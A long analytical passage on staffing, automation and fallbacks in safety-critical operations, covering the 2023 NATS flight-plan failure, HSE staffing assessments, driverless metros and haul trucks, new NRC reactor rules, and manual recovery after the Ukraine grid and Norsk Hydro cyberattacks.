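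### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

In the British case, the company employed people with the right skills, but the specialist it needed was at home when its system failed on a public holiday. NERL, the part of the air traffic company NATS that handles flights en route over the UK, lost its automatic flight-plan processing, which used fixed rules rather than AI. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel, traces the failure to one flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

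The software had to find the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. For the exit, it used a point with the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. In the airline's plan, the code referred to Devil's Lake. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it, treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself so that air traffic controllers would not receive false information. The backup ran the same software and also disconnected itself. This common-cause failure took about 20 seconds.

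The panel found that the cause was the software's failure to keep working after it received this plan. A July 2024 addendum reports that the original 2018 version would have set the plan aside for manual handling. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, rewrote the software in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible.

Staffing appears in a separate list of factors that made the fault take longer to find and repair. The panel's timeline shows how slowly the problem reached the people who could solve it.

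| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 a.m. | Main and backup systems both reject the flight plan |
| 8:59 a.m. | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 9:06 a.m. | The on-call specialist is first contacted and helps remotely |
| 10:12 a.m. | The specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:00 a.m. | Restrictions on flights begin |
| 11:47 a.m. | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 a.m. | NERL contacts a design expert; full restarts begin, without success |
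| 12:32 p.m. | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 p.m. | The manufacturer joins a call |
| 2:27 p.m. | Automatic processing resumes |
| 6:03 p.m. | The last restrictions end |

NERL scheduled its specialists around planned maintenance rather than air traffic. They did no maintenance on weekends and public holidays, so on those days they were on call at home. Airlines and airports told the panel that the day of the incident was one of the busiest of the year for passengers, though NERL replied that every summer day is very busy. The specialist on call could not perform a full restart remotely and took about an hour and a half to travel to the site.

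The engineers also followed a fixed order for calling in help, which put the manufacturer last. Nobody was in overall charge of the incident, and the documents did not clearly show how the systems were connected. NERL could not readily verify the specialist's password.

The specialist's absence probably mattered less than the delay in calling the manufacturer. The full restarts failed because a second system, which passed flight plans to the first, resent the faulty plan each time the two reconnected. Frequentis Comsoft's engineers understood how the two systems interacted and estimate that they found the solution within half an hour.

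Automatic processing resumed one hour and 48 minutes after the manufacturer joined the call. If NERL had called the manufacturer at 9:06 and the work had taken as long, the system would have been back at 10:54, just before the flight restrictions began. That estimate is optimistic, because earlier checks had already ruled out several causes by the time the manufacturer actually joined. If the specialist had been on site at 9:06 and the other steps had taken as long as they did, the system would have been back at about 11:46. Calling the manufacturer earlier would therefore have saved more time than having the specialist on site, and would have cost almost nothing.

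NERL calculated that keeping such specialists at its two control centres around the clock would take 102 more engineering staff and cost £11.5–16.9 million a year. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75–100 million. The extra staff would cover their cost if they prevented a failure of this size every four to nine years, but they would only have shortened this one, which weakens the financial case for them. The panel favoured extra cover during the summer and at other busy times.

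NERL had also planned its manual data entry for ordinary days, when the software rejected few flight plans and seven terminals at the Swanwick centre were enough. Staff entering every plan by hand could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700–800 in a typical busy hour. Raising manual capacity to 80% of the automatic system's would have required about 200 more people on the roster during the busiest seven months. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified the extra staff.

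### How overtime leads to more overtime

A permanent staff shortage can do damage even without an emergency. If a control room needs 800 hours of cover a week, 20 people can provide it by working 40 hours each. When two leave, the remaining 18 must average about 44 hours. If two of those fall ill, 16 people work 50 hours each, and if the long weeks persuade another two to resign, the last 14 work about 57. Hiring is slow to help because a trainee may take months or years to qualify and takes up an experienced colleague's time.

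American air traffic control shows parts of this cycle. The National Academies reported in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) that controllers worked about 2.2 million hours of overtime in 2024, which cost more than $200 million. Each controller worked about 167 hours of overtime on average, roughly four times as much as in 2013. The shortage was partly due to uneven distribution, since some facilities had more controllers than their staffing targets while others had too few.

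Moving staff can make a shortage worse. In July 2024 the FAA transferred control of the airspace around Newark airport from Long Island to Philadelphia, partly because it had trouble staffing the New York facility. The radar data still came through New York, so the controllers now depended on long-distance lines as well. On 28 April 2025 they lost radar and radio contact for up to about 90 seconds because of an ordinary telecommunications failure that did not involve AI. Several controllers then took leave to recover from the stress, which left fewer people on duty. The FAA limited flights at Newark, partly because of the shortage and partly because of runway repairs.

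It is harder to show that overwork makes controllers leave. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said 15 to 20 controllers were retiring each day, up from about four. At 15 a day, more than 600 would have retired over the six-week shutdown, so the rate probably applied only to the worst days. The controllers were also working without pay, which could explain the retirements regardless of workload.

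Emergency dispatchers, who also work in control rooms, face a similar shortage. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch and a national association of state 911 administrators surveyed 774 American 911 centres and found that about a quarter of positions were vacant on average between 2019 and 2022. That figure is several years old and does not show whether people left because of overtime, low pay or distressing calls.

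For refinery staff, the CSB cites even older figures from an independent panel on Texas City. Operators and maintenance workers there averaged 27% overtime over four years (about 51 hours a week, assuming a 40-hour base), and several exceeded 68% (about 67 hours). The panel considered such overtime excessive and a symptom of understaffing.

Besides working long hours, the operators who stay may have to train newcomers, and they have fewer experienced colleagues to ask. If the company has automated the departed operators' work, they may also lose the skill to do it by hand.

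### The HSE method, applied to an invented plant

Around 2000, HSE noticed that chemical companies were reducing their operating crews and commissioned a method for checking whether the remaining staff could handle an emergency. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes the method, which tests whether the operators on duty could detect a dangerous fault, diagnose it and bring the process to a safe state in time. It doesn't calculate how many operators a plant needs.

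The assessment has two parts. First, a team that includes operators chooses worst-case scenarios. For each one, it answers yes-or-no questions based on six principles. The team then grades factors such as training, fatigue and teamwork on 12 "ladders", each with a line between acceptable and unacceptable practice.

A hypothetical chemical plant has four operators on the night shift, two at the console and two outside. The company wants to install an AI system that adjusts set points and sorts alarms, and to keep only one operator at the console and one outside. In the worst case, a cooling pump fails and someone has to open a hand valve within 12 minutes to save the reactor.

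| Principle | Four operators | Two operators and the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators supervise the process continuously | One stays at the console when the other leaves | The console is empty for up to 20 minutes when the outside operator needs help |
| Operators have few distractions | They share the phone calls and paperwork | One person does both and also answers the AI system's requests |
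| Information for diagnosis is available, correct and understandable | They can check different instruments and compare | The AI system gives a quick summary, which one person has to check |
| Communication links are reliable | A telephone line backs up the radio | The AI system's alerts and the radio share a network switch |
| People who need to help can arrive in time | An outside operator is always within four minutes of the valve | The outside operator may be eight minutes away, and the AI specialist 50 |
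| Operators can concentrate on recovery | One calls the fire brigade while the other works | The only console operator has to make the call |

The questions under the first principle include whether somebody is always in the control room and, if not, how long the operator may be away. In this case the operator may be away for 20 minutes, but the reactor takes only 12 to pass the point of no return. The arrangement fails if the operator has no way to learn of an alarm while away. If there is a way, the company has to show what it is, whether it is reliable, and whether it has a backup.

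Two operators can open the valve in time only if the AI system works. Four operators need one minute to notice the alarm, three to diagnose it, up to four to walk to the valve and one to open it, for a total of up to nine minutes. With two operators, the longer walk raises the total to 13 minutes, which is too late. If the AI system shortens the diagnosis from three minutes to one, the total falls to 11 minutes, which is just in time. But if the system is down, or gives a wrong diagnosis that an operator has to correct, the crew is too late again. The plant therefore needs to pass the test both with and without the AI system.

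On the lowest rung of the training ladder, new operators learn informally from colleagues. Near the top, all operators regularly practise responding to major accidents, in a simulator or in tabletop exercises. On the top rung, the company also reviews their training whenever staffing changes. In this plant, the exercises should include a scenario in which an AI system confidently identifies the wrong pump.

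After a failed assessment, the company could still run with fewer than four operators if it changed the plan. For example, it could install a valve that the console operator can open remotely, have site security call the fire brigade, and forbid the console operator to leave the room. Brabazon and Conlin recommend assessing the existing crew first, then changing the plan until it scores at least as well. The company should repeat the assessment within six months of the change.

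The method makes a company discuss a cut in detail before making it, but there is little evidence that it prevents accidents. Brabazon and Conlin judged it practical and hard to manipulate based on trials and participants' comments, not accident rates. A team could still pass an unsafe plan by choosing scenarios that are too mild. According to the foreword to the Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), HSE believes the process needs genuine workforce participation to be fully effective. The guide adds a ladder for automated plant, though it was written long before the AI systems companies are now considering.

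In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Human factors* guidance calls the method essential for assessing staffing before and after a change. After Texas City, the CSB asked the US workplace safety regulator to require safety reviews of staffing changes that could affect hazardous processes. A 2002 survey had found that only 44% of American chemical companies covered organisational change in such reviews.

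### Job cuts attributed to AI

Some companies have cut jobs and given AI as the reason, but there is little evidence about what happens when the jobs cut are those of industrial operators. To blame a later failure on such a cut, an investigator would need to know whether AI was the real reason for the cut, what work the departed staff did, and whether the failure was in that work.

The clearest example of a company reversing such cuts is the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologised and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. This admission is strong evidence that the bank had misjudged its need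 for staff, but the comparison with a refinery is limited because callers can be left on hold, whereas operators must respond promptly to a rising liquid level.

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. This is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Klarna had not rehired 700 people. The recruitment started as a small pilot, and much of the earlier reduction had come from not replacing people who left.

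Amazon traced its cloud outage of 20 October 2025 to a hidden defect in conventional automation that managed internet addresses, and did not mention staffing. Some commentators assumed that the loss of experienced engineers was to blame. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts eight days after the outage, so those cuts cannot have caused it. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then said that they were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Earlier departures could have slowed the repair, but nobody outside Amazon can tell whether they did without knowing who had left the relevant teams and how long the repair would otherwise have taken.

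There appears to be no well-documented public case of a refinery, power grid or air traffic service that replaced operators with AI and then rehired them or had an accident as a result. One likely reason is that few have replaced operators with AI. At most sites known to use AI in control, operators still make the changes or can take over.

A lack of accidents is weak evidence that such cuts are safe. BP combined the board operators' jobs in 1999, and the explosion came six years later. A company that replaced operators with AI in 2025 could easily go as long without an emergency that tests the smaller crew. It could find out much sooner whether that crew can cope by running simulated emergencies with the AI system switched off.

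## When an operation can run safely without operators

Another way to avoid having too few people in an emergency is to design the operation so that nobody is needed to respond. Driverless metros and unattended offshore platforms have worked roughly this way for decades, and driverless haul trucks have since 2008. All still depend on staff somewhere. The argument for removing operators is much weaker where an operation cannot safely stop.

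### The case for removing people

On 28 February 1975, a London Underground train failed to stop at Moorgate station, where the line ended, and ran into the wall beyond the platform. The crash killed 43 people, including the driver, and investigators never established why he had not braked. No automation was involved. A train that stops automatically at the end of the line prevents this kind of accident, whatever the driver's condition.

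Operators may also be in danger at the controls, and driverless trucks remove that risk for drivers. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, accounts for about half of fatal accidents in American mines each year, according to Bellanca, Ryan and Orr.

Companies often automate work and keep a person to monitor it, but experiments show that people are poor at monitoring automation that performs consistently. Even a fully attentive supervisor may react too late. If a machine hits something three seconds after a fault, and the supervisor needs ten seconds to notice the fault, understand it and press "stop", the supervisor cannot prevent the collision.

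Naming that person as the backup can even increase the danger. Suppose a machine has a dangerous fault once in ten years, and the company assumes that its supervisor will catch nine faults in ten, when the supervisor would actually catch none. The company would calculate a rate of one accident in 100 years and might decide that it doesn't need a collision sensor, although the real rate would still be one in ten years.

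*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes a collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia in May 2019. A trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee looked for a fault in one of them, another reversed into an excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. The excavator's driver was unhurt. The reversing bulldozer's camera views were on a small side panel, and no collision-avoidance system was working. The bulldozer was following programmed coordinates, with no sign that AI was involved.

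### Driverless metros

Britain's rail regulator, ORR, explains that railways grade their automation from 0 to 4, with less reliance on staff at each higher grade. At grade 4, a train can run with no staff on board. UITP, the international public transport association, says such metros have run for more than 40 years and cover over 1,000 kilometres. Their control systems generally follow fixed rules and do not need AI.

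This long record is good evidence that unattended trains can work, but it doesn't show how much safety comes from removing the driver. Many driverless lines are new and have platform doors. If eight of the ten people killed on an older line fell or jumped onto the track, doors could prevent those eight deaths with or without a driver. A fair comparison would be with staffed lines that have similar doors and signalling. UITP's *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) instead draws on the experience of networks that had already chosen automation.

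People also take over when the automation fails, which brings back some of the risk of manual operation. In Kuala Lumpur on 24 May 2021, a driver was manually operating an empty train when it went the wrong way and hit an automated train carrying passengers. The accident, which did not involve AI, injured more than 200 people.

According to Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros*, either the system itself or staff in the control centre handle emergencies on a grade 4 line. The line also needs maintenance crews and people who can reach a stranded train. Researchers at the Community of Metros, a group that compares metro systems, found that some metros keep an attendant on every train even though the trains can run without one.

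Ordinary railways have much less experience with unattended trains. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports 49 automatic runs covering about 392 kilometres, each with a safety driver on board. Even if none of the runs had a dangerous failure, the true rate could be as high as one in 17 runs (at 95% confidence).

### Autonomous haul trucks

About 1,070 driverless haul trucks were working in mines worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The trucks follow lanes and speed limits that people set in the control system, although *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) discusses them as artificial intelligence.

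Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the mining company Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at sites with drivers. For a fleet that runs 600,000 hours a year, that is about one near miss every six years without drivers and ten with them. Most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so differences in roads, training or management may explain part of the gap. But drivers may not report their own near misses, which would make the sites with drivers look safer than they are.

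Figures from BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia are harder to interpret. Its overall rate of haul-truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the financial years 2014 and 2018, while BHP was introducing driverless trucks. But Pascoe and colleagues studied what appears to be the same mine over the same years and found an average of 968 incidents per million hours for trucks with drivers and 866 for driverless ones, which is only about 11% lower.

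Both averages are higher than the mine's starting rate of 590, so the two analyses probably counted incidents or hours differently. The fall of more than 90% also includes the effects of any other changes at the mine during those years. Comparing the two kinds of truck directly is more useful, but a simple count treats a truck that slides on an empty road the same as one that nearly hits a person. Pascoe and colleagues concluded that automation had changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them.

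Many of the remaining risks with driverless haul trucks come from people who still work near them. Between January 2010 and May 2021, Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 incidents involving these trucks. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one in which a truck turned into the path of a water cart at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground.

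The trucks also need supervision. People control them from rooms on site and in Perth, according to the regulator, quoted in the Australian trucking magazine Fully Loaded. Companies told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation generally caused no redundancies, because people changed roles and the mines needed more software, sensor and electrical specialists.

### Unattended offshore platforms

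Oil and gas companies have used platforms without permanent crews since the 1970s. Staff elsewhere open and close the valves and crews visit for maintenance, so the platforms don't need AI. In 2016 Norway's petroleum directorate took a positive view of very simple platforms without a helicopter deck or lifeboats (*Norway Says "Yes" to Unmanned Wellheads*, The Maritime Executive, 2016). Companies had already used such platforms in Danish and Dutch waters.

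The main safety benefit is that fewer people are exposed. Twenty people living on a platform all year spend about 175,000 hours there. Six people who visit for 20 twelve-hour days spend 1,440 hours, or less than 1% as many. But the risk does not fall as much as the hours, because the visits include the dangerous work of climbing aboard and opening equipment. Public accident rates for similar platforms with and without crews appear to be scarce, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

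A walkway incident at Norway's Tambar platform, which is controlled from the Ula field, shows that visits to remotely controlled platforms carry risk. The incident did not involve AI. According to Offshore Energy's *Norway*, the regulator said it could have been a major accident under slightly different circumstances, because a similar incident at another landing point could have hit hydrocarbon pipelines. The regulator traced the breaches of regulations to Aker BP's planning.

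Extra safety equipment can also increase the number of maintenance visits. OE Digital's *Less is more* cites a report by the engineering company Ramboll, which found that most designs for unattended platforms would fail Norway's detailed guidelines. The guidelines favoured more protective systems, which need more maintenance. A fire pump that protects a permanent crew may do more harm than good on an unattended platform if technicians have to keep travelling out to service it.

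### Nuclear reactors without a safety role for operators

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. One day later, it still produces roughly 0.5% of its earlier heat output, or 15 megawatts for a reactor that ran at 3,000. In the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which did not involve AI, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. A tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

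A day after shutdown, a 10-megawatt reactor would produce only about 50 kilowatts of heat, which the right design could lose through its walls without pumps or operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for plants like this, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five tests. The plant must meet its safety limits during accidents without human action, and a wider risk analysis must reach the same result. No required safety function can depend on an operator. Credible human mistakes must not disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not make manual control necessary. The analysis must also find that the plant needs no important human action as an extra layer of protection.

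The test for human mistakes is especially useful because a technician may still be able to close the wrong valve in a plant that needs no help from people.

Plants that pass still have staff, called generally licensed reactor operators, who replace the operators the NRC licenses individually (Perkins Coie, *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*).

In May 2026 the NRC proposed further rules, Part 57, for very small reactors. To qualify, a design would have to limit the dose at the site boundary in an accident to 1 rem, about three years of natural background radiation in the United States. It could contain no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine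 reports that one licensed operator might oversee several reactors. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, reads the proposal as allowing reactors to run with no staff on site, if the NRC approves (*Part 57*).

The NRC's proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would keep individual operator licences at plants where operators may affect public safety. At the others, operators would need training and a programme to keep them proficient, but no medical examination. The NRC expects that "very long periods" may pass before anyone has to adjust some of these reactors by hand. Operators are unlikely to stay good at such a rare task, which is acceptable only if safety doesn't depend on them.

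The deadline for the final rule was 23 November 2026. Both sets of rules rely mainly on engineering analysis, because these designs have far less operating experience behind them than driverless metros. The physics of a small reactor makes the argument stronger than it would be for a large one, but an analysis can still omit an event that nobody thought of.

### What a usable safe state requires

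If an automated controller fails when the nearest person is two hours away, the process must be able to reach a safe state without outside help. A valve that closes only on a command from a distant control room will not close if the failure has cut the line to that room. The process must then stay safe for at least two hours, and stopping it must not endanger anyone else.

How long the process has to stay safe depends on how many others need help:

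Holding time > wait for a free crew + travel time + time to secure the process

Companies should compare how long sites can stay safe without operators with how long crews would need to secure all the sites that one cause could stop together. For example, if a site has eight hours of battery-powered cooling and a crew needs three hours to reach and secure it, the crew can finish in time. But if a storm stops ten such sites and the company has one crew, the last site would not be secured for 30 hours.

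Machines that stop safely must also not restart unexpectedly. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that stopped correctly when a communications trailer failed. Two workers went to recover them. Other vehicles nearby had been keeping the trucks stationary, and when staff deactivated those vehicles, the trucks returned to autonomous mode. Both moved forward as the workers were boarding, but neither worker was hurt. The trucks should have stayed locked until the workers released them.

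| Operation | Safe state | Can reach it without outside help? | Can stay there until people arrive? | Harmless to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | Stopped, preferably at a station | Usually; the brakes can apply automatically | For a limited time, with passengers on board | Mostly, on a closed track |
| Haul truck | Stopped with its brakes on | Usually, but it may slide on a wet road | Yes, if it cannot restart | Mostly, on a closed road |
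| Robotaxi in a blackout | Parked out of traffic | Not always; some wait for remote staff | Yes | No, if it blocks an emergency crew |
| Refinery unit | Shut down, cooled and at low pressure | Partly; some equipment needs outside power or cooling | Only if nothing leaks and any necessary cooling continues | Only if nothing escapes |
| Interconnected grid | None that keeps customers supplied | No | No | No; a blackout affects hospitals and other plants |
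| Aircraft in flight | On the ground | Rarely; it needs a suitable runway | Not in the air, because fuel runs out | Not until it has landed clear of other traffic |

Of these operations, the metro can most easily run safely without operators, but fire is an exception. A burning train that stops in a tunnel may trap its passengers in smoke, so it should continue to a station if it can. Staff or software must be able to tell a fire from an emergency in which the train should stop at once.

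A refinery unit can shut itself down, but it then has to be started up again, and incidents are much more likely during start-up. An oversensitive system that stops the unit unnecessarily four times a year adds four start-ups. The company may be able to rely on automation for the shutdown and still need experienced people to restart the unit.

Parts of a grid can also protect themselves, but disconnecting a power station to save its turbines may black out a city. Some small aircraft have an emergency system that can land without a pilot, but it still needs a runway, and other aircraft must stay out of the way.

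### Whether people handle what designers did not foresee

The main objection to removing operators is that they prevent accidents as well as cause them. Investigators study the accidents operators cause but may have no record of those they prevent. If operators cause four accidents in a decade and prevent ten, a company that looks only at accident reports will wrongly conclude that it would be safer without them.

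Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from wet mine roads. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that drivers at the Jimblebar mine could see heavier rain, slow down and warn each other. The driverless trucks could not detect a wet road, so people had to set lower speed limits for them. Loss of traction accounted for 27% of the driverless trucks' incidents at the mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an alert driver would probably do better, but say it is not known whether driverless trucks lose traction more often overall.

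This evidence only partly supports the objection, because rain is foreseeable and the mine could add sensors to measure it. The example shows that people can make up for something a design leaves out, which is useful but less impressive than handling an entirely new emergency.

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the signal to change direction from reaching the motors, and no AI was involved. A driver would probably have noticed immediately and might have had time to brake.

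People have also improvised successfully in some well-known emergencies. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an airliner after take-off from New York, and its pilots landed on the Hudson River with all 155 people surviving. Air traffic controllers and pilots landed thousands of aircraft during the FAA's network failure in 2026. AI did not cause either emergency. These cases are famous partly because they ended well, so they can't show how often improvisation works.

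Unexpected events can also hurt the people who might have handled them. Lightning once struck a driverless truck in Western Australia and made a tyre explode, damaging the cab and potentially seriously injuring a driver, had one been in it.

AI might reduce the need for people to improvise if it can handle situations that fixed rules do not cover, but it can also fail in unexpected ways. A company could get better evidence about whether an operation can run safely without operators by recording every time a person overrides the automation, then running the same situation in a simulator without the override. The record should include overrides that made things worse.

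### Where the type of operation decides the answer

Removing operators reduces harm if they cause and suffer more harm in total than they prevent. The argument for removal is strong for haul trucks, because the danger to the driver is large and stopping is usually safe. A grid operator already works far from the high-voltage equipment and may have to keep a city supplied during a fault, so removal offers much less benefit and could do much more harm.

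The argument that a person cannot take over within three seconds applies to every operation, because it depends on the time available. It justifies an automatic shut-off for the fastest faults, even in a refinery or a power station, but not removing the person who has 20 minutes to find a leak or decide which customers to disconnect. An article in Decarbonisation Technology (2026) about the automation company ABB's technology predicts that the move toward autonomy will be gradual and that operators will remain central where safety and accountability cannot be compromised.

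A company can also move people out of danger while keeping operators at the controls. At Texas City, the 15 people who died were in or near trailers beside the unit, not at the control board. Moving the trailers away would have protected them.

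## Keeping operations running when the automation fails

An operation that cannot simply stop needs a fallback for when its automation fails. The fallback can use equipment, people or both, but each measure protects against only some failures. An invented water utility, with 12 pumping stations, eight reservoirs, a treatment works and two operators on each shift, illustrates the differences. An AI system in a supplier's data centre sets the pump speeds and recommends chemical doses. It saves the utility $1,000 a day by running the pumps mostly at night, when electricity is cheap.

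### A simpler controller within fixed limits

The utility could let the AI system run the pumps only while each reservoir is between 40% and 90% full. If a reservoir's level leaves that range, or no command arrives for 15 minutes, a conventional controller at the pumping station takes over. It starts the pumps when the reservoir falls to 50% and stops them at 80%. It needs no forecast and no link to the data centre, so it works whether the AI system has stopped sending commands or is sending bad ones.

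The lower limit determines how long an operator has to act if this controller fails too. Suppose a reservoir must never fall below 20%, and loses 10% of its capacity an hour at peak demand with the pumps stopped. A limit of 40% gives the operator two hours, while a limit of 25% gives only 30 minutes. But a higher limit leaves the AI system less room to save electricity.

When the simpler controller takes over from the AI, it should start from the current pump speed and adjust it gradually, because a sudden change can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes. An operator should approve the return to AI control, or control could keep switching between the two systems.

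Running the simpler controller ten days a year would cost the utility $10,000 in lost savings. Upkeep probably costs more, because engineers have to test the controller and review its limits whenever demand changes, for example after a new housing estate opens. The controller also needs its own level sensor. If the two systems shared one, both could rely on the same false reading, as the controller and the operator did at Texas City.

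Standards bodies have begun to cover such arrangements. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 report from ISO, the international standards organisation, on using safety functions without AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. Another ISO document from that year deals with transferring control and checking that a system remains controllable.

### Another supplier, or a copy on site

A backup system with different software protects the utility from a defect in the main one. In the beta-factor model, if each system is unavailable 0.1% of the time and using different software lowers β from 5% to 1%, the average time both are down falls from 27 minutes a year to about six. The utility has to pay for a second system, test two sets of updates and train its operators on both. That is expensive for an average saving of 21 minutes a year, but the average does not reflect the main benefit, which is protection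 from a rare defect that could stop both systems for days.

The utility also has to find out whether the two suppliers are independent, because both may use the same AI model. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners advises companies to make suppliers explain where the AI models in their products come from and where those models run.

A copy of the model on the utility's own computers can keep running if the internet connection breaks, the AI provider has an outage, or the provider withdraws the model, though a government order might still forbid the utility to use it. The guidance suggests asking suppliers whether their products can work on site without constant internet access, and notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need a connection to function.

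To run a local copy of the model, the utility would have to buy and maintain the computers, and might have to accept a smaller, less accurate version. A local copy also makes the same mistakes as the remote original. Some software that appears to be local checks its licence over the internet and stops if it gets no answer. Disconnecting a test installation from the internet for a day is the simplest way to find out whether the software does this.

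### Reserve staff and less work

Reserve staff help when manual operation takes more people than the shift has. If the utility paid two people $100 a day each to be on call, it would spend $73,000 a year, while adding two operators to every shift at $45 an hour would cost about $788,000. But the reserves may take an hour to arrive, so something else has to keep the process safe until then. They also need practice, perhaps more than the regular operators, because they spend less time at the plant.

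Shedding work early reduces the number of people needed. The utility could leave some pumps at a fixed speed, postpone maintenance and ask large customers to use less water. If these steps cost $5,000, and waiting too long would cost $200,000, they are worth taking whenever the chance of serious trouble is above 2.5%. At that threshold, 39 of every 40 early cuts would prove unnecessary. Managers may find those cuts hard to defend afterwards, so the utility should decide in advance what will trigger them. Waymo made a similar trade-off when it suspended its Bay Area service before the storm of 23 November 2026.

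Regular manual operation helps operators keep their skills. It also uncovers faults in the manual equipment, such as a seized valve or a missing key, that could otherwise go unnoticed for years. Operating manually one day a month would cost the utility $12,000 a year in lost savings, and operators might make more mistakes on those days. Research on pilots suggests that practicing only once a year would not be enough to maintain the mental skills.

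### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The attack also disabled some of the equipment the companies needed to restore power remotely. There is no sign that AI was involved.

Field staff drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual control and closed the circuit breakers by hand. The training organisation SANS reports in *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* that all customers had power again within three to six hours. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:35 p.m. and had restored power to all its customers by 6:56 p.m.

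This worked partly because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, as E&E News explains. The crews also knew where to go. But the dispatchers could not do their usual work from the control room, and Kyivoblenergo had trouble receiving calls from customers reporting outages.

Restoring the automation took much longer than restoring the power. CISA reported in late February 2016 that all three companies were still running under "constrained operations". The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, says the companies were still operating substations manually more than two months after the attack.

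Operating manually for a long period can require many more people than getting through the first evening. Keeping one person at each of 30 substations around the clock would take 126 people working 40-hour weeks. A few travelling crews could cover the same substations with far fewer people, but they would be slower to reach the next fault.

SANS points out that losing the control software does not by itself cause a blackout, because electricity keeps flowing through breakers that are already closed. A distribution company can therefore run without its software for some time, though at greater risk. SANS also warns that companies more dependent on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand.

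In 2016, American utilities debated whether they could run the grid manually if automation failed. Tom Fanning, then chief executive of Southern Company, said they could because "we used to do it". Marty Edwards, a government specialist in industrial cybersecurity, was more cautious, telling E&E News that manual control was easier for a utility with its staff in one small region than for one spread over several states. Three other specialists wanted to put more people and non-programmable controls back into the most vital parts of the grid. One of them remembered a man called Fred who slept at a substation and changed settings when told to.

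Cris Thomas, of the security company Tenable, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefences "a step backward". His objection has some merit if both are funded from the same budget. But manual controls also help after a software defect or a failed update, which better defences against hackers would not prevent.

The Ukrainian recovery is strong evidence that manual controls are valuable in a local network, but weaker evidence that they are valuable for a whole grid. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the country's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected only a small share of customers. Crews reconnected substations to a grid that was still running. After a national blackout, they would also have had to restart power stations and balance supply and demand.

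### Norsk Hydro, 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro made its products with much more manual work for weeks after a ransomware infection on 19 March 2019. Ransomware makes files unreadable until the victim pays, and Hydro refused. The infection disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs, and the company took its whole network offline, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. As in Ukraine, there is no sign that AI was involved.

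The effect varied by division. Two days after the infection, Hydro's *Update on cyber attacks March 21* reported normal or nearly normal production of energy, alumina, primary metal and rolled products, with more manual work in some plants. Extruded Solutions, which presses heated aluminium through shaped tools called dies to make parts such as window frames, was at about 50% of normal capacity.

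A week later, three of the four units in Extruded Solutions had reached 80–85%, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber-attack March 28*. The fourth, Building Systems, was at 40–50%, up from 20% the day before. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* puts the whole division at 85–90%. Recovery then seems to have stalled for a while, since Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) still gives about 85% after five weeks. Small differences between these figures mean little because Hydro switched between measures of capacity, output and "value creation".

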